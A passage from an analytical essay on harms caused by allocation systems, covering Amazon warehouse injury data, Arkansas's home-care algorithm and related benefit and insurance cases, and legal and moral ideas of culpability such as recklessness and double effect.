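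In 2022 the Soteria team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker. Amazon asked Core AI, an internal group of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion, finding that people who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might be frailer, with a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury".

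Core AI acknowledged that it could not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that injured people slow down. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to make 212 picks an hour but, months after hurting his shoulder, could manage only 55. In Core AI's data he would have looked like a slow worker with an injury. The group also had no figures for workers' target rates, so it could not test whether high targets made them rush.

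Another team, Project Elderwand, approached the question through ergonomics, the study of how to fit work to the body. They set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect the lower back. Pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. But this is exactly the percentage by which it would cut the number of picks:

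(2,398 − 1,940) / 2,398 = 19.1 per cent

The team therefore seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. They also estimated that each extra 100 items in a shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which would make the benefit only 3 or 4 per cent. The two figures may refer to different injuries, but the likely benefit is uncertain.

Amazon tested software meant to enforce the limit by imposing breaks, and says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. Its own witness in a Washington state case gave a technical reason: the software could not hold people to the limit. If so, the trial was a good reason to try another method, such as lowering the expected rate, but it did not show that fewer repetitions would fail to protect workers' backs.

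### Amazon's injury figures

American employers must record every work injury that needs more than first aid. The Senate staff calculated Amazon's rate from these records and set it beside the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which is the comparison Amazon prefers:

| Year | Amazon, injuries per 100 full-time workers | Average for large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
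| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's injury rate fell by about 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, a drop the company emphasises, but 2019 was an exceptionally bad year, with a rate 24 per cent higher than in 2017. The 2023 rate was only about 10 per cent lower than the 2017 rate and had hardly changed since 2020.

Amazon's preferred comparison is largely with itself. The company says the comparison is fair because the warehouses it includes have 1,400 employees on average, but Amazon operated 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size and employed nearly 80 per cent of the people in them. When the Senate staff removed Amazon from the industry figures, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

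Amazon's delivery speed is a poor guide to how fast its workers pick and pack. The company says its deliveries got faster because it stores products closer to customers and handles them in fewer steps. The fall in injuries that Amazon reports over the same period is therefore weak evidence for its claim that speed doesn't cause them.

More recent figures are mixed. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of Amazon's data by a coalition of unions, found that the company's 2024 injury rate was still more than 80 per cent above its goal of halving injuries by 2025. It also found that the rate of serious injuries was nearly twice that of other warehouses, and that 38 per cent of Amazon's workers were at sites where the overall injury rate had risen since 2023. In January 2026, Amazon's legal chief, David Zapolsky, and his colleagues told the European Parliament's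 employment committee that the company's injury rate in the EU had improved by 31 per cent over five years and was better than industry averages where data existed. They did not give the rate itself.

### Whether the pace causes the injuries

Amazon's total injury rate is almost double that of other warehouses, though this doesn't prove that its fast pace is responsible. Differences in how companies classify injuries can't explain the gap, because the total includes both injuries that move workers to lighter duties and those that lead to lost days. The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon workers a year had an injury that moved them to lighter duties, against 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes. This is a reasonable objection to that comparison, since a company that finds light work for injured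 people will have more of these cases and fewer lost days. Amazon's rate of injuries with lost days fell by 75 per cent from 2019 to 2023. The Senate staff suspect that Amazon's on-site clinics keep some injuries out of the records, which would make the true gap larger. Amazon denies this and says that a federal investigation found only small clerical errors.

Staff turnover is another possible explanation, because people new to a physical job tend to get hurt more often. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injuries at Amazon rose by as much as 59 per cent in the busiest periods of 2023, such as the Prime Day sale. Those periods bring intense pressure, but also longer hours and many new recruits, and injury counts alone can't separate their effects. The spring of 2020 is more informative, because injuries fell sharply after Amazon stopped warning people for slowness, even though it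 was hiring heavily, which should have pushed injuries up. However, staff also had unlimited unpaid leave at the time, so people with sore backs could stay at home instead of reporting an injury, which makes the effect of pace hard to isolate.

The kind of work matters too. Another Amazon team compared productivity with injuries between 2017 and 2022 and found a strong correlation in robotic warehouses, but little or none in several other types of warehouse. An Amazon witness later criticised the team for not adjusting for how long people had worked there.

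In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, outside researchers Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses using the injury records that employers file with the federal government. Robotic sites had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more minor ones. This pattern makes sense because robots bring the goods to workers, which saves a great deal of walking and carrying but leaves workers standing in one place and repeating the same reach for as long as the containers keep coming. The findings partly support both Amazon's claim that robots make work safer and its critics' claim that they make it more harmful. However, the study compares technologies rather than targets, and the two kinds of warehouse may differ in age, size and the goods they handle.

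A Washington judge considered much of this evidence when the state accused Amazon of exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, the judge ruled in 2024 that the state had not proved that the pace was hazardous, and Amazon says an appeal upheld the decision. The ruling did not establish that the pace was safe.

Pace probably contributes to strains in repetitive jobs, especially picking in robotic warehouses, where the ergonomic analysis, the correlation and the excess of minor injuries all support this. Nobody knows how much of the gap between Amazon and other warehouses pace explains, and nobody has shown that a tightening target causes more injuries than an equally demanding fixed one.

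An experiment could settle at least the question of pace. Amazon could add a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between containers at randomly chosen workstations, leave the rest as they are and compare injuries. Turnover, tasks and reporting would then be much the same in both groups. The Soteria team proposed piloting such gaps in 2022, but Core AI advised against it and Amazon did not go ahead.

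## Administrative harm and physical harm

Physical harm means injury, illness or death, and the injury rates at Amazon's warehouses are one measure of it. Administrative harm is a loss caused by a recorded decision, such as a refusal, a cut in hours, a low rank or a dismissal. Courier C, who gets no hours, suffers this kind of harm. Administrative harm can lead to physical harm. A patient who ranks low for a liver may die waiting, and a district that loses a fire company may lose more people in fires. But the two kinds of harm leave different evidence, which affects who notices them and who has to answer for them.

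An administrative harm usually leaves a record with a name, a date and a figure, so an auditor can find it years later. But the record uses the organisation's own terms, so somebody who has lost a third of their home care may appear only as a client with a new care level. A physical harm, such as a fall or a pressure sore, is obvious to anyone who sees the person, but a housebound person may have hardly any visitors.

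A cut in hours takes effect on the date in the notice, while an injury may follow the next day or build up over years. By then the person may be older and the organisation may have made several more decisions about them, so it is hard to say what caused the injury. The cause of the cut is clear because the file records who decided what.

Administrative harm is easier to undo than physical harm, at least in principle. An official can cancel a decision and pay back money, but can't supply the meals that an aide would have cooked last month. But physical harm doesn't always last longer. A sprained wrist heals in weeks, while a family that loses its home because an agency wrongly stopped a benefit may never get it back.

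The organisation that makes a decision also records it, because it needs the record to run the service. If anyone records the injury, it is usually a hospital, an employer or a coroner. Hospital staff may not know that the person's service was cut, and the agency may never learn that the person fell, so the connection is found only if someone compares the two records.

### How researchers classify these harms

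CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI harm into tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible harm, which cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. These categories do not match physical and administrative harm well. Anyone with access to the file can verify that a person's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and the loss has obvious material effects, so it looks tangible by CSET's definition. The person's fear of ending up in a nursing home would be intangible.

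The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, uses a form based on CSET's scheme, with one question about the level of tangible harm and another about access to services such as health care. The form therefore records lost services, but someone who counts only the answers to the first question could overlook them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of the same incidents in 13 categories. It rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events. Allocation systems often cause harm this way, through thousands of similar decisions.

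Administrative harm comes closest to what *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby and colleagues, 2022) calls allocative harm, one of its five types of harm. The other four concern how systems represent social groups, how well they work for different users, how they affect relations between people, and how they affect society as a whole. Shelby and colleagues trace allocative harm to beliefs about social groups that shape how a system distributes resources. C's loss did not come from such beliefs, so administrative harm is the broader concept. Physical harm is not one of the five types, so an injury has to be classified under one or more of them. Shelby and colleagues accept that harms do not always fit into a single type.

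*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) adds that an allocation harm may be an immediate or a later effect of a system's output, depending on the system. Software that rejects an applicant causes the loss at once, while software that gives a manager a score causes it only if the manager acts on the score. An injury that results from the rejection is one step further from the system's output.

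Administrative harm is different from "administrative burden". Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, use that term for the difficulties people face in dealing with the state, including the effort of learning about a programme, the work of complying with its demands, and the psychological strain. In an interview with Thomhave, Donald Moynihan distinguished it from red tape, which tends to refer to the rules rather than to people's experience of them. Burden and harm can each occur without the other. Somebody can spend weeks on paperwork and still receive every hour of care they asked for, or lose half their hours without filling in a form. The burden matters most when a person wants to challenge a loss, because the loss stands if the appeal is too difficult to make.

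### A closed account, a strained back and an airline seat

If a delivery platform's software closes a courier's account after several late orders, the courier suffers administrative harm. The harm may remain administrative if the courier has savings and the platform reopens the account with back pay. If the courier can no longer afford asthma medicine, physical harm may follow. The threat of closure can also lead to physical harm even when the account stays open, as when a courier rides against the traffic to avoid being late and is hit by a car.

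Physical harm can also come first, as with strain injuries from fast, repetitive work. A warehouse picker may hurt a shoulder even though no one made a decision about that picker in particular. The administrative harm follows if the picker slows down and gets a warning or loses the job.

The removal of a passenger from United Express flight 3411 is harder to classify as administrative or physical harm. On 9 April 2017, the airline wanted four seats on a full flight from Chicago to Louisville for crew members who had to work from there. Staff offered vouchers worth several hundred dollars, but too few passengers volunteered. They then used a computer to help choose four passengers, partly by fare class and frequent-flyer status. Three left, but David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, refused, and airport security officers dragged him off the plane. His lawyer said he had lost two front teeth and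 suffered a concussion and a broken nose.

All four passengers lost their seats through the same selection, but only Dao was hurt. His injuries came from the force officers used to enforce the decision, not from losing the seat. The computer had no part in that force, and staff could have prevented it by offering more money. United later raised its limit for such offers to 10,000 dollars, which suggests that the shortage of seats was partly due to the limit on what the airline was willing to pay.

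Administrative and physical harm are better understood as two kinds of loss that often form a sequence than as two stages of one process. The picker's injury came before the administrative harm, and three of the passengers were not physically harmed. The distinction affects how to count harms. Counting a cut in care and the resulting fall as two harms may exaggerate the total, but counting only falls leaves out everyone who stayed safe because a relative gave up a job to look after them.

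### Arkansas's algorithm for home care

The Arkansas case covers the whole sequence, from a score to a reported injury. The state's ARChoices programme uses Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, to pay for help at home for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and used their own judgement to set the hours of care. The maximum was 48 hours a week in a programme for older people and 56 in one for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

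In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged the two programmes and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor still asked a long list of questions, and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers and diagnoses. It worked like a flowchart, sorting people into groups by their symptoms, conditions and ability to do things such as eat or use the toilet. Each group came with a fixed number of hours.

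On a handful of questions, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at the non-profit law firm Legal Aid of Arkansas, found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, replied that any such system has difficult cases at the margin.

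The new system, though, limited most people to fewer than 40 hours of care a week and allowed more only under special conditions, such as dependence on a breathing machine. This made cuts certain for people who had received the most care and met none of those conditions. Someone who had 56 hours, for example, would lose more than 16 of them, however accurately the assessor filled in the form.

Forty-seven per cent of recipients lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). That was over 3,000 people, as the programme had more than 7,000 members at the time. The state said that a substantial share had gained hours, but recipients complained that it produced no figures for gains or losses. Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, had her care cut from 46 hours to 35, and Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had hers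 cut from 56 to 32.

### From lost hours to injuries

Dobbs's 56 hours of care a week came to 8 a day. An aide got her up at eight and made breakfast, returned at lunchtime, and came back in the evening to help her to bed. The cut to 32 hours a week, a reduction of 43 per cent, left her about 4 hours 34 minutes a day. If the aide kept the morning and evening visits at a little over two hours each, no time would remain for a lunchtime visit. Someone who cannot get to the toilet alone might then wait from mid-morning until evening. The physical effect of the cut depends on the length of the gap between visits.

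Seven recipients who sued in 2017 had lost an average of 43 per cent of their care. They had sat in their own waste, gone without meals and risked falls, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). In a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, De Liban also described people getting bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

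These accounts come from the recipients and their lawyer, who had an interest in winning the case, and some describe a risk rather than an injury. But they are specific and what one would expect when people who cannot move or wash unaided lose hours of help. The evidence on how many people were hurt is much weaker. A court later ordered the department to publish monthly figures, but the department's *Court Ordered Information* page reports only the number of assessments and reassessments and does not count falls or bed sores.

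A simple calculation shows why such injuries could escape notice. Suppose that 1,000 people go through the assessment and 47 per cent lose hours, as in Arkansas. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the cuts take effect, that half of those affected have nobody to fill the gap, and that going without help adds 10 percentage points to a person's yearly risk of serious injury. The number of extra injuries is

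1,000 × 0.47 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 21

If 200 of these frail people would have had a serious injury anyway, chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about 13. Hospital staff would have little reason to notice 21 more, and no individual patient could easily prove that the cuts caused their injury. Because the algorithm has sharp cutoffs between groups, a researcher could run a better test by comparing people who just reached a higher group with people who just missed it. They would be almost equally frail but receive very different hours, so a clear difference in injuries would point to the cuts.

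Somebody could have stepped in at each factor in the calculation. The state could have made fewer or slower cuts. Fries says he advises governments to let existing recipients keep their hours or lose them gradually, and to leave staff some room to adjust the result. Arkansas did neither. The assessors saw the person's condition but no longer had authority to change the hours. De Liban recalled that they blamed the computer.

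If a recipient files a timely appeal against a cut, the state must continue the existing hours until after a hearing. Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy, was due to have his hours cut from 56 to 32. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that his appeal put the reduction on hold and that he won. By De Liban's count, at one point before the federal court ruled, 196 people had appealed and only nine had succeeded.

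Finally, relatives can provide the missing care. Ledgerwood's mother had already given up her job to care for him, and the programme paid her a small hourly rate. If a mother keeps providing that care unpaid, her son may come to no physical harm, but only because she has lost the income instead.

### Errors, reasons and rulings in Arkansas

Jacobs sued the state in federal court, and the judge heard the case over three days in October 2016. De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying, to work out from Jacobs's assessment which group she belonged in. The result differed from the state's. The software had put Jacobs in a group for people with less severe needs, and the state's lawyer admitted a mistake.

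According to The Markup (2020), the lawsuit revealed that the software company had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The company accepted that its coding of cerebral palsy was an error. It had also used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems, and Fries later told the state that the omission had reduced the hours of about 19 per cent of recipients. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version, though he thought the version that included diabetes problems was a slightly better match for Arkansas.

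A large share of the cuts probably came from the rule working as the state intended, rather than from these faults. If 47 per cent of recipients lost hours and the diabetes version affected 19 per cent, at least 28 per cent lost hours for some other reason. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people out of more than 7,000, so it can explain only part of that 28 per cent. These figures are rough and may describe different dates.

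The state argued that the old system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients said the state had no evidence of this. The state also said the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that an objective tool would allocate the hours. A federal official confirmed that nurses could not go back to using their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

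These are fair reasons for using a standard method. Two nurses may well give different hours to people with the same needs, and a person whose nurse is strict has no way of knowing. But these reasons do not explain why most people could have no more than 40 hours. The algorithm determined how much care one group received relative to another, while the state chose how many hours to provide. Fries acknowledged that one could argue for giving everybody much more care, and defended the algorithm as a way to divide what the state had.

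Osman, Paul and Weil go further in *Calculated Need*, arguing that no automated tool for this purpose is good. They studied related algorithms that decide who is eligible for home care, and found that a person who qualifies in one state may not qualify in another. In their view, such tools enforce a budget while only appearing to measure need. The differences between states show that the eligibility cutoff is a political choice, but a standard assessment could still be useful, because even a state with a generous budget would have to decide who needs 20 hours and who needs 60.

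The courts mostly ruled on how the state had made the change, not on whether people had enough care. In Jacobs's case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on the claim that the state had not adequately explained the cut, but for the state on the claim that the system lacked clear standards. The state changed its notices and kept using the algorithm.

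The seven people who sued in 2017 went to a state court instead and argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice. The court temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours, and that November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. According to the summary in Midpage (2017), the Supreme Court reasoned that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later, such as going without food or missing treatment. That was enough for a temporary order but was not a final finding that the algorithm had injured them.

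In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department responded with an emergency rule, which legislators approved within days. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court. In 2019 the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

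A court in Idaho rejected the state's budget formula itself. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the state built the formula from 733 usable records out of 3,512 and did not update it for rising costs. The budget of Larkin Seiler, a man with cerebral palsy, fell from 52,000 dollars in 2007 to 28,000 in 2012. The judge found the formula so unreliable that its results were unconstitutionally arbitrary. The court might have accepted a more accurate formula that produced equally small budgets.

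### Arkansas after 2019 and Nebraska in 2026

Arkansas replaced its algorithm with another in January 2019, and three more recipients sued. Each had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The new assessment reduced care for Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor and ended it for Ginger Elder. All three asked to keep their hours while they appealed, but the department stopped or cut their care anyway. It admitted this and called it a mistake. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (Justia, 2022), Dearmore and Taylor went without services for about three months and Elder for about two.

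During that time they skipped meals, fell while trying to manage alone and missed medical treatment, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023). The firm says it told the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that the department was failing to continue people's benefits during appeals. In December 2022 the appeals court let the case against the officials go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The department settled the following August for $460,000 and agreed to change its procedures. The law provided for benefits to continue during an appeal, but the department's staff and computers did not apply this safeguard.

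Other states continue to adopt tools from the same family, which come from interRAI, a non-profit network of researchers headed by Fries. In Nebraska, nearly 900 people with disabilities had their funding cut after the state adopted an interRAI assessment, according to an NBC News report summarised in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). The state says the tool has also let more than 700 people gain access to services, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Benefits slashed* (2026). Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the assessment.

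Those gains matter, because a person who has never received care can be as badly off as one who loses it, but they do not cancel out the losses. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes two brothers in their forties whom a psychologist had found to need one-to-one care around the clock. The assessment placed both brothers two levels lower than before, though the state later moved one up a level because he breathes through an opening in his windpipe. Their family had arranged its life around the higher level for more than 40 years.

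In August 2026 the state hired a consultancy for a four-month review of the tool, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation* (2026). Nicholas Bessey, a disabled resident, has asked a court to stop the state from using its current process until it meets legal standards. Reviewing the tool before the cuts would have cost the state some months of savings, but it would have helped the people who lost care more than a review afterwards.

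### nH Predict and the length of nursing care

Medicare is the federal health insurance mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Private insurers run an alternative called Medicare Advantage. They receive a set payment for each member, so they keep more of it when the member spends fewer days in a nursing home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients leaving hospital will need care by comparing them with similar past patients.

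In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the company used the nH Predict software to end coverage while patients' doctors still considered care necessary. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and his family says it spent about $150,000 on his care between the end of his coverage and his death a year later. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

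No court has settled which account is right. In February 2025 a federal judge let some of the claims go ahead and dismissed others. The surviving claims concern promises in the insurance contract rather than bodily harm. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say using nH Predict was inconsistent with this (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, these documents include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

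Those records could be better evidence of how the software was used than either side's description. If coverage nearly always ended on the predicted day, a clinician's signature on every refusal would not prove that the clinician made the decision. But the match alone would not prove that the software did, because a good forecast should often agree with a good doctor. Cases where the software predicted a short stay and the patient's doctor recommended a longer one would be more informative. If reviewers almost always followed the forecast in those cases, and the company penalised reviewers who did not, it would be hard to maintain that the tool was only a guide.

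The best-known figure in the lawsuit, a 90 per cent error rate, is less informative. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but they also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeeded and 2 failed. The other 9,980 refusals were not tested, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent. It is probably below 90 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures are still worrying because, if they are right, almost every wrong refusal would have stood.

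The case has also moved so slowly that two plaintiffs have died before trial. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing from September 2025, lists Carol Clemens and William Hull as plaintiffs in their own names. A year later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists representatives of their estates instead. The filings don't suggest that a refusal caused either death, but neither plaintiff can receive any more care, even if the case succeeds. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their expert evidence, so a trial was still some way off.

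### WISeR and payment from savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial of advance approval, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. If a doctor doesn't ask in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

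The aim is reasonable, because some of these treatments do little for many of the patients who get them, and unnecessary surgery is itself a physical harm. The programme excludes emergency care, a clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request, and doctors can resubmit requests.

The companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for their performance on measures such as speed and the experience of doctors and patients. If the share is 10 per cent, a company that refuses a 10,000-dollar operation earns 1,000 dollars before any adjustment, whether or not the operation would have helped the patient. It loses that payment only if Medicare ends up paying for the operation after all, for example because someone successfully contests the refusal. The quality adjustment could correct this, but only if it reflects what happens to patients who go without treatment.

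A critic quoted by Raw Story doubted that officials knew how to tell whether the trial was helping or hurting patients. The agency in charge promised strict oversight and said that automated tools would support clinical decisions, not replace them. Counts of requests, approvals and dollars saved do not measure patients' health, so to settle the disagreement Medicare would need to follow the patients whose treatment it refused and compare their pain, mobility and later hospital stays with those of similar patients in states outside the trial. It is well placed to do this because it already holds the hospital claims for both groups. In Arkansas, by contrast, different parties held the information about cuts and about injuries.

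### Whether administrative harm is the lesser kind

Many people would rank administrative harm below physical harm. Officials can reverse a decision, pay arrears and apologise, but they cannot undo a death or an amputation. If every refusal counted as seriously as an injury, no organisation could run a waiting list. People who lose a service can also often protect themselves by appealing, borrowing money, turning to relatives or looking for another job.

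This is persuasive for losses of similar size and permanence. Most people would rather lose a month's wages and get them back than break a leg. But it is less useful for ranking real cases, because few people would choose to lose all their home care, an administrative harm, to avoid a minor strain, a physical one.

It also overestimates what reversal achieves. When Arkansas gave Elder her care back, the plaintiffs argued that this did not make up for the treatment she had missed or the suffering in between, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas recorded in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021). The US Supreme Court made a similar point in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which Brown and colleagues discuss. It held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments, because stopping them first could deprive someone entitled to help of "the very means by which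 to live while he waits".

Another objection is that the ranking can affect what organisations look for. An agency that regards a cut as minor paperwork has little reason to ask what happened to the person afterwards. It will then find no injuries, which appears to confirm that the cut was minor.

The defence still partly holds, because it would also be a mistake to treat every low rank or lost shift as a danger to health. An agency that investigated them all with equal care would have less time for the people at serious risk. The urgency of a case depends on how long the person can safely go without what they have lost. A courier with savings may manage for some weeks without work, and back pay would repair most of the damage. Someone who cannot get out of bed alone may be in danger by the next morning, so they need their care hours to continue while officials work out whether the cut was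 right.

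## What "without intent" means and whether it excuses anyone

A person who can't get out of bed alone and is left there all day is in the same danger whether officials wanted this, expected it or never thought about it. Their state of mind matters a great deal, however, when judging the officials. People who run allocation systems often answer complaints by saying, usually truthfully, that they meant no harm. But "without intent" covers several states of mind, some of which are serious faults.

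### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, defines four kinds of culpability. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), twenty-five states have provisions influenced by these definitions.

A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They act negligently if they should be aware of such a risk but aren't. For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen falls outside all four categories.

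The Code treats "with intent" as another way of saying "purposely", so harm done without intent can still be knowing, reckless or negligent. If the definition of an offence doesn't mention a mental state, recklessness is enough for guilt and negligence is not.

Most of the harms in allocation systems are not crimes, but the same distinctions help in judging them morally. Suppose that the courier firm's software cuts A's half-hour rest to nothing, and that A collapses from exhaustion. The people behind the software could stand in any of these relations to the collapse:

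| | Designer | Manager | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Removes the rest so that A will collapse and leave | Switches the software on for that reason | Orders it for that reason |
| Knowledge | Sees in a test that A gets no rest, and knows what that will do | Sees that A is close to collapse and renews the plan | Reads the manager's report and keeps the saving |
| Recklessness | Suspects that the rest could vanish but sets no minimum | Hears that A nearly crashed and changes nothing | Hears that testing is unfinished and insists on starting |
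| Negligence | Never runs the test | Never looks at the rota | Never asks whether anyone has checked |
| None of these | Tests carefully, but a later phone update records riding as rest | Sees normal rests on the rota and a courier who seems well | Pays for regular checks, which find nothing wrong |

The three people may belong in different rows. The designer might have been negligent and the manager reckless, while the owner acted knowingly. Asking whether the firm intended the harm is then a poor way to judge fault, because the answer is no even though all three people are at fault.

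Large systems also blur the line between knowledge and recklessness. In the earlier home-care calculation, with its partly invented figures, about 212 people went without help, and each had an extra one-in-ten risk of serious injury. An official could truthfully say of any one of them that the cut would probably do no such damage. But if the risks are independent, the probability that it injures none of the 212 is

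0.9^212 ≈ 0.0000000002

or about one in 5 billion. An official who had these figures would know that the cuts were going to injure somebody, without knowing whom.

Calling this knowledge seems hasty. A company that builds a long tunnel can also be practically certain that somebody will get hurt, but few people would compare it to a man who knowingly injures a colleague. The tunnel may be acceptable if it is worth the risk and the company has done what it reasonably can to reduce that risk. The definition of recklessness includes a similar test, because the risk must be unjustifiable, but the definition of knowledge does not. Recklessness is therefore probably the better category for most foreseen harm in large systems.

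### The excusing argument

The defence that nobody meant any harm can be set out in four steps:

1. The designers aimed only at efficiency.
2. The harm was neither their end nor their means.
3. Harm that is neither an end nor a means is at worst an accident.
4. So nobody wronged the people who suffered it.

The first premise is often true, though we can't prove it from the model. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone can frame any decision as the solution to an optimisation problem by choosing a suitable objective and constraints. A manager who dislikes C could decide to drop C first, then pick the wage bill as the objective because it gives that result, and the algebra would be the same as an honest manager's.

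"Efficiency" also doesn't fully describe an aim until somebody says what is to be saved, and for whom. A rota on which all three couriers work 8 hours costs 360 pounds, and it is optimal for a firm that wants to pay its couriers as much as it can. A firm that chooses to minimise the wage bill is putting its own money ahead of the couriers'. That choice may be proper, but somebody can be asked to defend it.

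### Whether dropping someone is a means

The second premise draws on an old idea in moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that causing a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end is sometimes permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the second could be justified.

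A traditional version of the doctrine of double effect sets four conditions for permitting an act that has both good and bad effects. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

One way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that the loss did not happen and ask whether the gain would remain. In Leonia, drivers would still save their ten seconds if every resident were away on holiday, so the noise and danger are side effects. P's exclusion from the rehabilitation programme is also a side effect, because Q would benefit just as much if the programme found a second place. But moving an hour's deliveries from C to B saves the firm 6 pounds only because C goes unpaid. If the firm still had to pay C for that hour,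 the move would leave it 9 pounds worse off. C's lost pay is therefore a means, and the second premise is false in this case.

The manager could reply that the firm needed only a smaller wage bill, and that C's lack of money was no use to anyone. Jonathan Bennett observed that the first bomber pilot could similarly say he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. Almost nobody accepts this reply, but it is hard to say why. This is the "problem of closeness", the difficulty of deciding when a harm is so close to the means that anyone who intends the means must also intend the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

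C's lost pay is an easy case, because the 15 pounds the firm saves is the same money C doesn't receive. C's unpaid rent is less closely tied to the saving, since the firm would save just as much if C had rich parents. The Arkansas cuts lie in between. The state saved money by withdrawing aides' visits. It gained nothing from anyone's hunger or bed sores, and would have saved as much if neighbours had stepped in. But for someone who cannot reach the toilet alone, going without the visit and waiting in their own waste are nearly the same event.

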